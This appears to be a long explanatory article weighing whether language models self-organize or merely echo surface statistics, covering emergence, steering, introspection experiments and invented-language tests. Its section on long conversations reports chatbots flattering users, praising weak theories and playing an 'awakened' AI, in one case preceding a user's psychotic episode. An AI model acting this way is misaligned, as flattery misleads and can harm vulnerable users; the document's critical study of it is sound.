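Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems such as water, complex behaviour arises from simple, nearly identical parts. "Knowledge-in" systems such as brains, economies and language models take in a great deal of structure from a complex environment. Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. Evolution shaped the habits of individual birds, for instance, but a flock's coordinated movement arises from how the birds respond to each other. A claim of emergence in such a system has to identify both the local mechanism and the global property. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call the global property emergent if training has in effect programmed it.

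Training is a serious difficulty for the claim that language models organize themselves. Gradient descent adjusts each weight individually to fit text that people wrote, which comes close to imposing order part by part from outside. The claim is easier to defend for interactions among token vectors, or among several models, after training, when the weights stay fixed.

Three-digit addition illustrates how demanding the standard is. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Many AI researchers use "emergence" to mean jumps like this.

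Part of the jump may come from the scoring. Suppose each answer has three digits, a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, and only a fully correct answer counts. The score is then p³. If p is 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 for the three models, they score about 1, 8 and 80 percent, so a much more gradual improvement on single digits looks like a jump on whole sums. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reported in 2023 that some supposedly sudden abilities improve smoothly under finer measures, although other researchers doubt that this holds generally.

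Even a real jump would not meet the standard. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and a network might add most of them correctly using a mix of memorized sums and partial tricks. Another network might have formed internal variables for the sum of two digits and for whether to carry a 1, which is how children learn to add. Both networks could score 80 percent. To show emergence in the second, a researcher would have to find those variables inside the network and show that they predict its answers, including its mistakes, without reference to individual weights.

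Krakauer and colleagues think the most provocative evidence comes from networks that seem to form an internal model of their subject, such as the board of a game, but they consider even this evidence incomplete. The theory that Song and colleagues want would have the right form, since it would replace billions of weights with a short description. But if it covered only outputs, it would not satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, who hold that the external behaviour of a trained system cannot establish emergence by itself.

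### Noise as a sign of life

In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues look for lifelike qualities in model behavior that no rule predicts. Their group includes Tom Froese, a researcher in embodied cognition who has long argued that living things need some indeterminism for meaning to affect what they do.

The argument for this claim starts from the practical problem that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its operator has fixed every setting that should make it repeatable. One cause is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. With rounding to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000 because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Large models split their sums among many processors that finish in no fixed order, and the network can amplify the tiny differences until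 it produces a different word.

Karelin and colleagues infer that each run is a unique event. They favour the enactive theory of mind, in which meaning arises only for a being that must keep itself going in the face of risk. On this theory, a program that anyone can restart without loss has nothing at stake. Unrepeatable runs would make language models slightly "mortal", and Karelin and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the models' abilities.

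Under one proposed practical test of lifelike autonomy, a system passes if it is intrinsically unpredictable and still produces meaningful output that fits the context. It fails if someone can remove the randomness without affecting its behaviour.

Today's language models probably fail. The paper acknowledges that deterministic methods exist and are usually just slower, and it reports no experiment in which a model got worse without the noise. The rounding differences come from the hardware, so they are not intrinsic to the model, even if the network amplifies them. The comparison with mortality is also loose, because Geoffrey Hinton's term "mortal computation" refers to programs that cannot outlive their hardware, whereas an operator can copy frozen weights to another machine.

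### A thermostat for topics

Lenia is a computer simulation in which smooth patterns move around and keep their shape, like simple organisms. In *Semantic Lenia*, Kayama (2026) adapts Lenia's rules to language models and reports "homeostatic solitons", texts that hover near a chosen concept without getting stuck on it. Homeostasis means keeping a condition steady, as a body does with its temperature.

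The method intervenes at every token. It takes the vector that the network produces just before scoring and measures how close it is to a target, the average vector of words such as "computer", "memory" and "algorithm". This closeness, U, runs from 0 to 1. The method then changes the score of each token i:

new score = old score + α · G(U) · S_i

Here S_i is the token's similarity to the target and α is the strength of the intervention. G decides the direction:

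G(U) = 2 exp(−(U − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1, or 0 if U is below μ − 1.18σ

With μ = 0.49 and σ = 0.03, one of the settings Kayama highlights, G is positive when U is between about 0.455 and 0.525, which makes words about computers more likely. Above 0.525, G is negative and makes them less likely. Below 0.455, the method does nothing.

Kayama steered models toward computers as they continued "The secret to a happy life is a lot like", and toward music as they continued a sentence about the brain. The models were Gemma with 7 billion parameters and two versions of Llama, with 8 and 70 billion. Kayama tested 779 combinations of μ and σ. In a narrow, V-shaped band of settings, the texts mixed the prompt's subject with the steered one without collapsing into repetition. One text moved from how people handle loss to "Turing was Algorithm Man".

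The homeostasis comes from G, which is added to the model and works like a thermostat. The V shape also follows from the formula, as Kayama explains, because a larger σ widens the range in which the correction acts. The steered texts did not last longer than ordinary ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, unsteered text also ran to the limit of 150 tokens, and 91 percent of its three-token sequences were unique, compared with 98 percent for the soliton. A cruder method that always pushed toward the target collapsed into repetition at once, with 7 percent unique. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that steering works better when the push is restrained.

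Two other results depend more on the models themselves. When Kayama repeated a sweep on a different graphics processor, rounding differences changed the text in 146 of the 779 cases, mostly along the edges of the band. This fits what Karelin and colleagues say about amplified noise, although the steering kept those texts near a tipping point. The larger Llama model also needed about twice the push of the smaller one, which Kayama attributes to a "syntactic inertia" that grows with size. This could be an intrinsic property, but two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the larger one ran at reduced numerical precision. All the texts came from two prompts and one random seed, too few starting points to establish an attractor.

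### Theories from long conversations

Some claims of self-organization come from people's own chats with AI. In one paper's abstract, Tomaž Flegar contends that language models self-organize in a way that most engineers do not recognize. He writes that readers can see this by giving the paper to a chatbot and telling it to execute the "Universal prompt" in the appendix. The abstract lists ten models that did so and three that refused until the user pasted in the prompt by itself. This test cannot show that the behavior is intrinsic to the models, because the paper is part of the context and models tend to produce text that fits their context. A simple control would be to paste in a similar paper that argues the opposite.

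*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, addresses people whose chatbot has chosen a name, often "Nova", and thanks them for awakening it. It also addresses people whose chatbot has helped them discover a new theory, often involving evolution or recursion, and tells them how special they are.

According to the essay, pretraining makes models very good at inferring from small clues what kind of text they are continuing, and later training rewards replies that people like. A few leading questions are enough to indicate that the user wants a spiritual conversation with a newly awakened AI, so the model supplies one. The essay quotes someone who started from the working premise that the chatbot was conscious, asked it leading questions, and ended up in a mental health facility after a psychotic episode.

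The same mechanism makes a chatbot bad at judging theories about itself. The essay warns that models will praise any idea that rates above about three out of ten for coherence. Asking for brutal honesty just makes the model attack everything, which is no better for telling good ideas from bad ones. The essay advises people to write up their idea without AI and show it to other humans.

The essay's author clarifies in the comments that models may be conscious for all anyone knows. The author argues that a special conversation does not awaken them, so any consciousness they have is probably just as present when they help with geometry homework.

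Mirroring the user doesn't explain everything. People who have never met are unlikely to have all hinted at the name "Nova", so its popularity suggests a tendency in the models or their training. The essay itself says that conversations can drift into an "attractor basin" of grandiose thinking. Experiments in which models talk to each other are a better way to look for such basins because they involve no hopeful user.

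### Neither parrots nor agents

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reject the stochastic parrot metaphor without accepting that language models are autonomous. They find it unfair to parrots, which are living animals with rich emotional and communicative abilities. They also think it underrates the models, which can do far more than recombine tokens. And they point out that calling a system "stochastic" doesn't establish much about what it can do, because a human brain is also a collection of probabilistic processes at a low enough level, and a system's abilities depend on how such processes are organized.

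So far this resembles the complex-systems view, but Barandiaran and Almendros then ask whether the models are agents. They apply three conditions that Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009. A bacterium swimming toward sugar is their example of a system that meets all three.

| Condition | What it requires | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system produces or sustains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings | Its metabolism builds its own membrane and chemistry | People build it and keep it running |
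| Normativity | Its need to survive gives it standards of its own | Sugar sustains it and poison destroys it | Its goals come from training that people designed, and it has nothing at stake |
| Interactional asymmetry | It is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | It swims toward the sugar | It mostly reacts to prompts |

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that models partly meet the last condition when they are set up to write plans, use tools and respond to their own output. But overall they describe a chatbot as an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. Its text has the structure of human purposes because people with purposes wrote the training data and shaped the later training, though the chatbot has no purposes of its own. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had called such systems agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros think "(collective) intelligence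 without agency" is closer to the truth.

Agency in this sense requires much more than self-organization. Huygens's pendulum clocks, for example, synchronized without having any goals. Language models could therefore have intrinsic, lawful and self-organizing regularities and still not be agents, which is another reason to reject the HackerNoon article's step from physics to goals. The argument about mortality also has a gap when judged by the normativity condition, because being unrepeatable does not put a run at risk of anything.

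The verdict depends on the theory behind the conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if minds are essentially information processors, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. Their argument about individuality also relies partly on frozen weights, since they argue that a model's own activity does not directly affect it. This does not hold for systems that update their weights during use, although people still set the task and supply the machine.

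## Where the two views part, and what would tell them apart

The stochastic parrot view is about what a language model's words are connected to, while the claim of self-organization is about how its text develops as it keeps generating. Both can be true of the same system, as they are of the word-pair table built from the three sentences about Sam.

Suppose a program always picks the most frequent next word, continues the sentence when there is a tie, and starts each new sentence with "I", the most common first word. Starting from "I", it writes "I am Sam I am Sam I am Sam" forever. Starting from "green", it writes "green eggs and ham", then begins a new sentence and enters the same loop. Every other starting word leads there too. If someone changes a word in the loop to "like", the program writes "green eggs and ham" and then returns to "I am Sam". The loop is an attractor, even though the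 system has only ten words and represents nothing.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, studied such loops in a generator that chooses each word using only the previous one. Under greedy decoding each word has one successor, so their measure of repetition can grow without limit. They attribute much of the problem to language itself, because many different words have the same likely successor and the text keeps returning to it. Merging such words with their likely successors into single words reduced repetition in translation and in ordinary text generation. They extend the mathematics to models that use more context, but only if the probabilities stay close to those of the simpler generator, which is a strong assumption for a modern chatbot.

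A system can also represent meaning without having an attractor. For example, a model might read messages such as "Ann paid Ben back for lunch" and keep track of who owes whom. If someone adds a false £5 payment between two people, every later balance between them is off by £5, because nothing pulls the accounts back to the correct values.

| | No attractor | Attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Surface statistics only | The Sam table, with every next word equally likely | The Sam table, always taking the most frequent next word |
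| Represents meaning | A model that keeps track of debts | Two old friends whose conversations always end up at football |

Evidence about the rows therefore doesn't settle anything about the columns. The billing error in the HackerNoon article, for instance, isn't evidence for or against attractors. A chatbot stuck on one phrase may have an attractor, but the Sam table has one too.

The interesting claim about attractors is that runs of ordinary length reach a recognizable theme, phrase or cycle. The long-run mix of contexts in the theorem of Zekri and colleagues does not count as an attractor here, because even the Sam table with equally likely words has such a mix.

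### A testable definition of simple tool behaviour

The alternative to intrinsic dynamics is that a model behaves as a simple tool, meaning that its output depends on the present input and instructions, with no stable tendency that persists across changes in topic, wording and random seed. The seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, so changing it gives new draws from the same probabilities.

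Each change removes one ordinary explanation. A theme that disappears with a new topic probably came from the old topic. One that disappears when the tester rephrases the request came from the phrasing, and one that comes and goes with the random seed may be due to chance. The present input includes everything the software puts into the context, such as a developer's hidden instructions or notes saved from earlier chats. A tester should remove these or at least hold them constant.

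Even a loaded die fails this definition, and so does a model that gives its heroes the same few names regardless of the story. Failing it shows that a system favors some outcomes, which is not enough to establish an attractor or self-organization.

### The questions in dispute

Most of the disagreement that experiments can settle comes down to four questions.

- Are surface statistics enough? Sensible text rarely helps to decide, because familiar word patterns and the meaning of a request usually favour the same answer. Tasks like the invented languages of Zimmerman and colleagues avoid this problem.
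- Do runs return to characteristic states after a disturbance? It matters how long the tester waits. Kaplanski separates runs that merely move when someone inserts text from runs that are still elsewhere at the end.
- Does a compact law predict new data? A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of results, so it has to predict runs, topics or models that played no part in fitting it.
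- Does the order come from the model, its training or the loop? To find out, a researcher has to change one of them and hold the others fixed, for example by running the same model under two update rules.

A "no" to the question about surface statistics would refute the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, whatever the other answers were. The claim of lawful dynamics would gain support if the answers to the questions about returns and laws were "yes", but those answers would not refute the parrot view.

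### A ladder of evidence

*LLM "curving" via prompting*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, presents a prompt that is supposed to move a model from token-by-token prediction to "self-organization". The prompt defines self-organization and "gravity wells", then asks for a two-verse poem about self-organization. A reply suggests asking how many levels of evidence the effect survives, starting with changes of style and ending with causal tests. With small changes, these levels suit claims about model dynamics in general. Each level has its own null model, a simpler process that could produce the same result.

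| Evidence, from weak to strong | Null model to beat | How the null model could produce the result |
|---|---|---|
| Output style | Echo of the prompt | The text picks up the prompt's vocabulary |
| Reproducible behaviour | Sampling floor | Identical runs often end differently by chance |
| Changed token probabilities | N-gram table | Counting word sequences changes the probabilities too |
| Hidden-state trajectories | Embedding or clustering artefact | The way of measuring or grouping vectors creates the pattern |
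| Prediction of unseen cases | A different model | The law describes language in general, or text that many models trained on |
| Causal intervention | Update rule | The intervention writes the result directly into the state |

A null model can matter on more than one rung. An echo of the prompt, for instance, can be perfectly reproducible.

The reply recommends testing for an echo by comparing the forum user's prompt with one that has only the physics vocabulary, an abstract one of equal length, and one that shuffles labels such as "self-assembly" and "self-organization". If these controls give similar results, the vocabulary is probably responsible.

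Ape-language research from the 1960s and 1970s is the classic warning about reproducible behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts that researchers were impressed by cases such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird", but did not estimate how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace counted the apes' output systematically, it did not resemble structured language. Chance can matter just as much in feedback loops, since about 35 percent of Kaplanski's undisturbed pairs of runs ended in different groups.

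A researcher can read token probabilities directly, without sampling. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes contexts in which "I love oranges" appears a given number of times, followed by "I love", and measures the probability that the model completes the sentence the same way. One earlier appearance usually raised that probability. In a feedback loop, a phrase could entrench itself this way. A fixed word-pair table would not show the rise, because its counts never change. A fairer null model is a table that also counts the words in the current context, which would show the rise.

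Pictures of the paths taken by hidden states, the vectors inside the network, can look convincing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar problem with BERT. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's vectors, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer, the probe did better than guessing. But when they repeated the procedure on 100 copies of the network with random weights, they found that the probe did not do significantly better on any layer of the real BERT than on the random copies.

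A random network can still turn "wonderful" and "terrible" into different vectors, which is all that a probe needs. The result doesn't mean that BERT has no information about sentiment. It means that the probe's success is poor evidence that training produced it. The paper recommends calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. With 20 of them, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 5 percent threshold.

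Clustering can also mislead. When Kaplanski inserted very long texts, fewer runs seemed to stay in the group where the insertion had pushed them. About half of this dip was an artefact of timing, because the analysis assigned each run to a group while its recent text was mostly the insertion, then compared this with later text that the model had written.

A law that predicts unseen cases is harder to explain away, but it may not be specific to the model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) includes a good control for this, though it was designed for another purpose. It tested whether a model's answers about language predict that model's own probabilities better than a nearly identical model would, and found that they did not. A proposed law of one model's dynamics should be compared against a nearly identical model in the same way. If the law is meant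 to hold for all language models, success on a second model counts in its favour, but it should still fail on something, such as an n-gram table, because otherwise it may describe text rather than language models.

Causal intervention is the strongest kind of evidence because the researcher changes the supposed cause and watches the effect, but it can still mislead. Under Kaplanski's replace rule, inserted text becomes the next state, so the run "switches" by definition. To avoid this, Kaplanski showed the model the text for one step without saving it as the state. For changes inside the network, a comparable control is a random change of the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that even some causal methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. Real networks also contain backup pathways, so removing a real cause may not change the output.

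### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Asking a chatbot whether something draws it toward a theme can't replace testing for that pull. The chatbot may give a vivid, detailed yes, but that answer is more model output, and the question has just put the theme into the context.

Training text also contains plenty of material for such answers. In *Asking for a Friend (AI Research Protocols)*, a discussion on LessWrong, a user asks how to test a chatbot that seems to be conscious and to improve itself. One commenter replies that its claim to be conscious is very weak evidence, since the training text contains long discussions of consciousness. Another suggests trying similar prompts and checking whether the chatbot is getting better at solving problems. That check is useful because it tests part of the chatbot's story by measuring its performance.

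Temperature offers a simple test of introspection, because the experimenter knows the right answer. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Across real temperatures from 0 to 2, the models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a "factual" one. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentences, and no better than chance.

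The test is a little harsh, since temperature acts after the network has computed its scores. But attractors are even harder for a model to report on, because they are patterns across many runs. A model with fixed weights has only the current run in its context when it answers a question. Even with perfect access to its hidden states, it could not determine where runs on other topics end up.

Some self-reports do depend on what is happening inside the network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activity inside Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have made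 up the other details in their replies.

On these trials, though, "someone altered my state" and "my state is unusual" are always true together. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated them by adding trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections too, so they may detect that something is odd without distinguishing an injection from the effect of a prompt.

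Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a more exact task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They kept the text the same, altered the vector at one of ten positions and asked the model which one. Three models averaged between 44 and 66 percent correct, where guessing gives 10. Random changes of the same size left them below chance, so disturbance alone does not explain the result. However, the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. One model, a version of Llama, also tended to report changes that had not been made. With digit labels in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of trials where no vector was altered.

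Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report meets certain conditions. Singh and colleagues also require that the model represent its own state as a state, so they disagree partly about what "introspection" means. For claims about dynamics, that disagreement matters less than the large difference between locating a sudden internal disturbance and describing a tendency that unfolds over 30 turns.

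*Don't Ask* (2026) found that a model's numerical self-ratings draw on its internal states, but that asking for a rating disturbs those states and makes the ratings unreliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. As evidence in favour, it describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. A model's account of itself may therefore be a good source of hypotheses, but they still need testing.

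### A worked test

In an invented example, a user says that a chatbot drifts to the subject of the sea whatever the topic, as long as the opening message invites it to "let your thoughts flow". A tester picks unrelated topics, such as tax, bread and chess, and runs 20-turn conversations in which the human side says only "Go on" after the opening message. That message contains the invitation and a topic in the test condition, and "Tell me about" and the topic in the control condition. A conversation counts as reaching the theme if the last reply is mainly about the sea.

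The control runs reach the sea 30 percent of the time and the tested runs 50 percent. Whether this gap of 20 percentage points means much depends on the number of runs. With n runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random variation, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = √(0.46 / n)

With 20 runs each, 6 against 10 is a difference of about 1.3 standard errors, where the standard error is 0.15. If the invitation made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. With 50 runs each, 15 against 25 is a difference of about 2.1 standard errors, where the standard error is just under 0.10. Chance would produce a gap that large about 4 percent of the time.

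Even with 50 runs each, if the true rates are 30 and 50 percent, the difference will reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors only slightly more than half the time. About 90 runs each would raise this to 80 percent. Each run should be a separate conversation, because replies within the same conversation are not independent.

Biased scoring alone can create a gap between the conditions. Suppose unbiased scoring would count 18 of 50 control runs and 22 of 50 tested runs, a difference of only 0.8 standard errors. If a scorer who hopes for a difference rejects three borderline control runs and accepts three borderline tested ones, the counts become 15 and 25. The scorer should therefore see only the last replies, in random order, without knowing which condition each came from.

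The invitation also contains the word "flow", which might be enough to make the model write about water. A wording-only control keeps such words but drops the invitation to wander, as in "Keep a steady flow and go deep on this topic." If these runs also turn to the sea half the time, the prompt's wording explains the result. If they stay near 30 percent, the wording does not explain it.

The tester should write down the prediction before starting, including the theme, the scoring rule, the number of runs and the smallest gap that would count. Otherwise, the tester could search many themes and report whichever one shows a difference. If 20 themes vary independently and none has a real difference, the chance of finding at least one at the 5 percent level is still about 64 percent. If the user noticed the sea in old conversations, those conversations can't be used to confirm the prediction they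 suggested.

Success would show that the behaviour is reproducible, which is still only the second rung. To look for an attractor, the tester could wait until a run reaches the sea, ask a question about tax, and check ten turns later whether the conversation has returned to the sea. The tester should compare these runs with others that received the same question but had not reached the sea, because some of those will drift there anyway.

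If the control conversations, which are plain requests about tax, bread and chess, lead to the sea 30 percent of the time across different wordings and seeds, the model already fails the definition of a simple tool, regardless of the invitation's effect. Running the same conversations with another company's model would help explain why. A similar rate would suggest that the cause is shared training text, the repeated "Go on" or a scoring rule that is too loose. A much lower rate would suggest something particular to the first model or its training.

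## Tests that set the meaning of an instruction against familiar word patterns

Zimmerman and colleagues at the University of Vermont invented several languages to test whether surface statistics are enough. They described each language in ordinary English and asked models to write in it or translate into it. The languages break many conventions of written text, and one has no letters at all, so the familiar continuation is usually wrong.

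They tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and Meta's Llama 3. (The paper's main text lists GPT-4o, but its table of model details lists the older GPT-4.) They tested Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, which made five conditions in all. In thinking mode, it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Llama 3 was a base model, meaning it had been pretrained but had not gone through any later stages of training.

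Each condition produced 50 separate outputs for each of seven rules at temperature 0.7, for a total of 1,750. Most rules had three wordings, assigned at random, in case a model's success depended on one phrase. No prompt contained a complete sentence in the language the model had to produce, although one translation prompt included a worked example of a single word.

### Stories, double verbs and translations

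The story rules use a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as QJ and VX. One prompt asks for an ordinary story. Another lists the pairs, mentions that someone could make a language from them, and asks for a story in English. A third lists the same pairs and asks for a story in a language made from them. If models only repeated what was in the prompt, the last two prompts would produce about the same number of rare pairs.

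The double-verb rules keep the text in English but add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending -qw, next to each verb, as in "The sun rose studyqw over the horizon." A second version adds that the two verbs should be unrelated and that the extra one should feel random. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where neighbouring verbs are usually related. The cosine similarity of the two verbs' vectors measures how related the verbs are, and is close to 1 for near-synonyms and close to 0 for unrelated words.

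The two translation rules come with an answer key. One translates between two invented languages written in letters, under about 15 constraints. The ending -qw marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so a model that copies the ending gets the tense wrong. The other, named dan-1 in the paper, turns English into digits and punctuation under about 17 constraints.

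### One rule with its answer key

In dan-1, the digit 0 separates words. The digit 3 is a male or neutral pronoun, a 5 after it makes it female, and a 4 makes it possessive. "Cat" is 8, "father" is 7 and "mother" is 75, and a 6 makes any of these nouns possessive. The verb "to be" is 9, and a 5 puts it in the past tense. An exclamation mark adds a positive emotion, a hash sign adds a negative one, and a dash ends the sentence. The prompt spells out every digit as a word ("eight" is "cat"), so a model cannot copy the answer's digits from it.

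The model has to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The pieces are:

| English | Digits | English | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | 354 | his | 34 |
| mother's | 756 | cat's | 86 |
| cat | 8 | father | 7 |
| was happy | 95! | was sad | 95# |

With zeros between the words, the key is "354075608095!-3408607095#-". It has 26 characters, and the language has 11 symbols (eight digits and three marks), so the chance of typing the key at random is 1 in 11^26, or about 1 in 10^27.

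Qwen in thinking mode gave exactly this answer four times in the 50 outputs in the paper's appendix. Several of its other answers lack only the 4 that turns "she" into "her". Others have 9!5 where the key has 95!. Exact matching counts 9!5 as an error, although it is a reasonable reading because the prompt says the exclamation mark attaches "to the verb stem directly". Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that their keys may not be the only correct answers.

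The other conditions produced no exact matches on this rule. GPT-4o often left the word "cat" in the middle of a string of digits. OLMo sometimes wrote the digits out as words, and Llama tended to produce long repetitive rows of numbers. Even Qwen sometimes used all 4,096 of its allowed tokens on intermediate steps and never reached an answer.

### Results by model

The table gives median results. The story columns show what share of letter pairs in the output were rare. A perfect story would not reach 100 percent, because joining VF to PX also creates FP, which is not on the list. The translation columns show how similar the output was to the key, from 0 (no short runs of characters in common) to 1 (a perfect match).

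| Condition | Rare pairs, English requested | Rare pairs, invented language requested | Verb similarity, first and second version | Letter translation | Digit translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.91, 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.91, 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, no thinking | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.90, 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OLMo | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0.90, 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
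| Llama | 0.0% | 0.04% | 0.87, 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Of the five conditions, all but Llama clearly distinguished a language they were asked to use from one that the prompt merely mentioned. All five chose less related verbs when the rule required them, but Llama marked very few verbs. Fifty stories of 20 sentences each should contain at least 1,000 marked verbs, but Llama's contained 68 under the first version and 131 under the second.

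The story result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt that only mentions the invented language ends by asking for a story "in English", which is a strong surface cue for producing English. The double-verb result has another possible explanation too. The word "random" in a prompt might make a model's whole vocabulary more erratic, which would lower the similarity between neighbouring verbs. Comparing the ordinary verbs in successive sentences would show whether the rest of the story had stayed coherent.

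On the letter translation, every condition did much better than random strings. But a model could beat a random string just by copying its input, as Llama did in several runs, because the correct answer shares the name Mary and the roots of two verbs with the text to be translated. The untranslated text would be a better baseline.

The digit translation avoids this problem, so the argument depends mostly on it. Its main weaknesses are that it uses only one pair of sentences and that only one condition did well. Changing what the digits stand for would be an easy way to strengthen the test. If the prompt made 7 the cat and 8 the father, the correct answer would become "354085607095!-3407608095#-", and a system that follows the instructions should change its answer to match.

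Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as an existence proof. They argue that a few outputs that surface patterns cannot explain would refute the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, no matter how often the models fail elsewhere. They call behaviour "meaning-mediated" if it makes sense only given what an instruction says, and they do not claim that the models have human-like understanding or reasoning. They note that their tests cannot distinguish a model that never grasped a rule from one that grasped it but failed to produce the strange text it required.

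This logic is sound, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Qwen's later training included reinforcement learning, and it succeeded on the digits when it could also work step by step. Without the intermediate text, the same weights scored 0.05 instead of 0.65. The paper extends its conclusion to base models, for which the evidence is Llama's small number of marked verbs and its modest letter translations. Llama's failures are also hard to interpret, because a base model continues a prompt and has not been trained to carry out requests.

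### The pull of likely text

Models can follow an unfamiliar rule and still do better when the right answer is ordinary text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They reasoned that a model trained on web text to predict each word from the words before it, which is called autoregression, would show traces of that training in every other task. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, better when the correct answer was probable text, and, to a lesser extent, better when the input was probable text.

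Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding "Jryy" with a shift of 13 means counting back 13 places from each letter, which gives "Well". With a shift of 12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx", which is decoded the same way by counting back 12 places. But a shift of 13 is an old internet convention, and it is more than 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12.

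GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet: "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, and its first four words are the same lengths as those in the correct answer. GPT-4 seems to have used some information from the cipher and filled in the rest with plausible text.

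The other tasks show the same pull:

| Task for GPT-4 | More familiar case | Less familiar case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | 51% when the answer is probable text | 13% when it is improbable |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is probable text | 53% when it is improbable |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% for the most common variant | 23% for a rare variant |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% when the input is probable text | 11% when it is improbable |

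Arithmetic was affected too. When asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. It answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

These results are evidence against the idea that GPT-4 applied rules the way a calculator does, but they do not show that it had no rules. When the correct answer was an improbable jumble of words, GPT-4 still got it right 13 percent of the time when decoding and 53 percent of the time when reversing. Likely wording cannot explain those correct answers. People also find it easier to copy a sensible sentence than a meaningless one. The experiment shows that likelihood influences the answer, but the strong hypothesis requires surface patterns to explain the whole answer.

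McCoy and colleagues also left instruction tuning for later work, reasoning that pretraining takes much longer and probably shapes a model more. That was a reasonable place to start in 2023, but it makes their percentages a poor guide to current systems, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning and let the models work through intermediate steps.

The invented languages show that familiar word patterns still influenced a model from 2025. The first double-verb rule already calls for an irrelevant verb, yet the typical pair had a similarity of about 0.90, so models mostly added a verb closely related to the one already there. They stopped when the prompt emphasized this requirement. Qwen in thinking mode also mistakenly included some rare letter pairs in stories that were supposed to be in English, and it sometimes wrote "sqw" for "qw", perhaps because "sq" is a normal English spelling.

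GPT-4o's letter translations contain a particularly clear case, in which the model copied the pattern of an example in the prompt and changed only the name. The prompt's example of a family word is "vfmqimqiJohn", literally "he-before-before-John", which means John's grandfather. Mary's mother should therefore be "pxmqiMary", or "she-before-Mary", but in many of its 50 answers GPT-4o wrote "vfmqimqiMary", which means Mary's grandfather.

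Across the seven rules, the best single predictor of a low score was whether the answer had to avoid ordinary English words. Models scored lower on writing a story in rare letter pairs, which involves one main constraint, than on the double-verb rules, which involve two or three. Zimmerman and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they scored different rules in different ways. They suggest that a model may have learned a relation such as possession or past tense and still have trouble expressing it in symbols it has never used for that purpose. Ordinary benchmarks do little to reveal this problem. OLMo scores 85.6 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions whose results a program can check, but its median score on the digit translation was zero.

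### What a table of word sequences would have written

Zimmerman and colleagues used infini-gram, the sequence-counting project, to see how an n-gram table, the simplest statistical alternative to a language model, would have continued these prompts. The program finds the longest ending of a prompt that occurs anywhere in a collection of text, and predicts whatever most often came next there.

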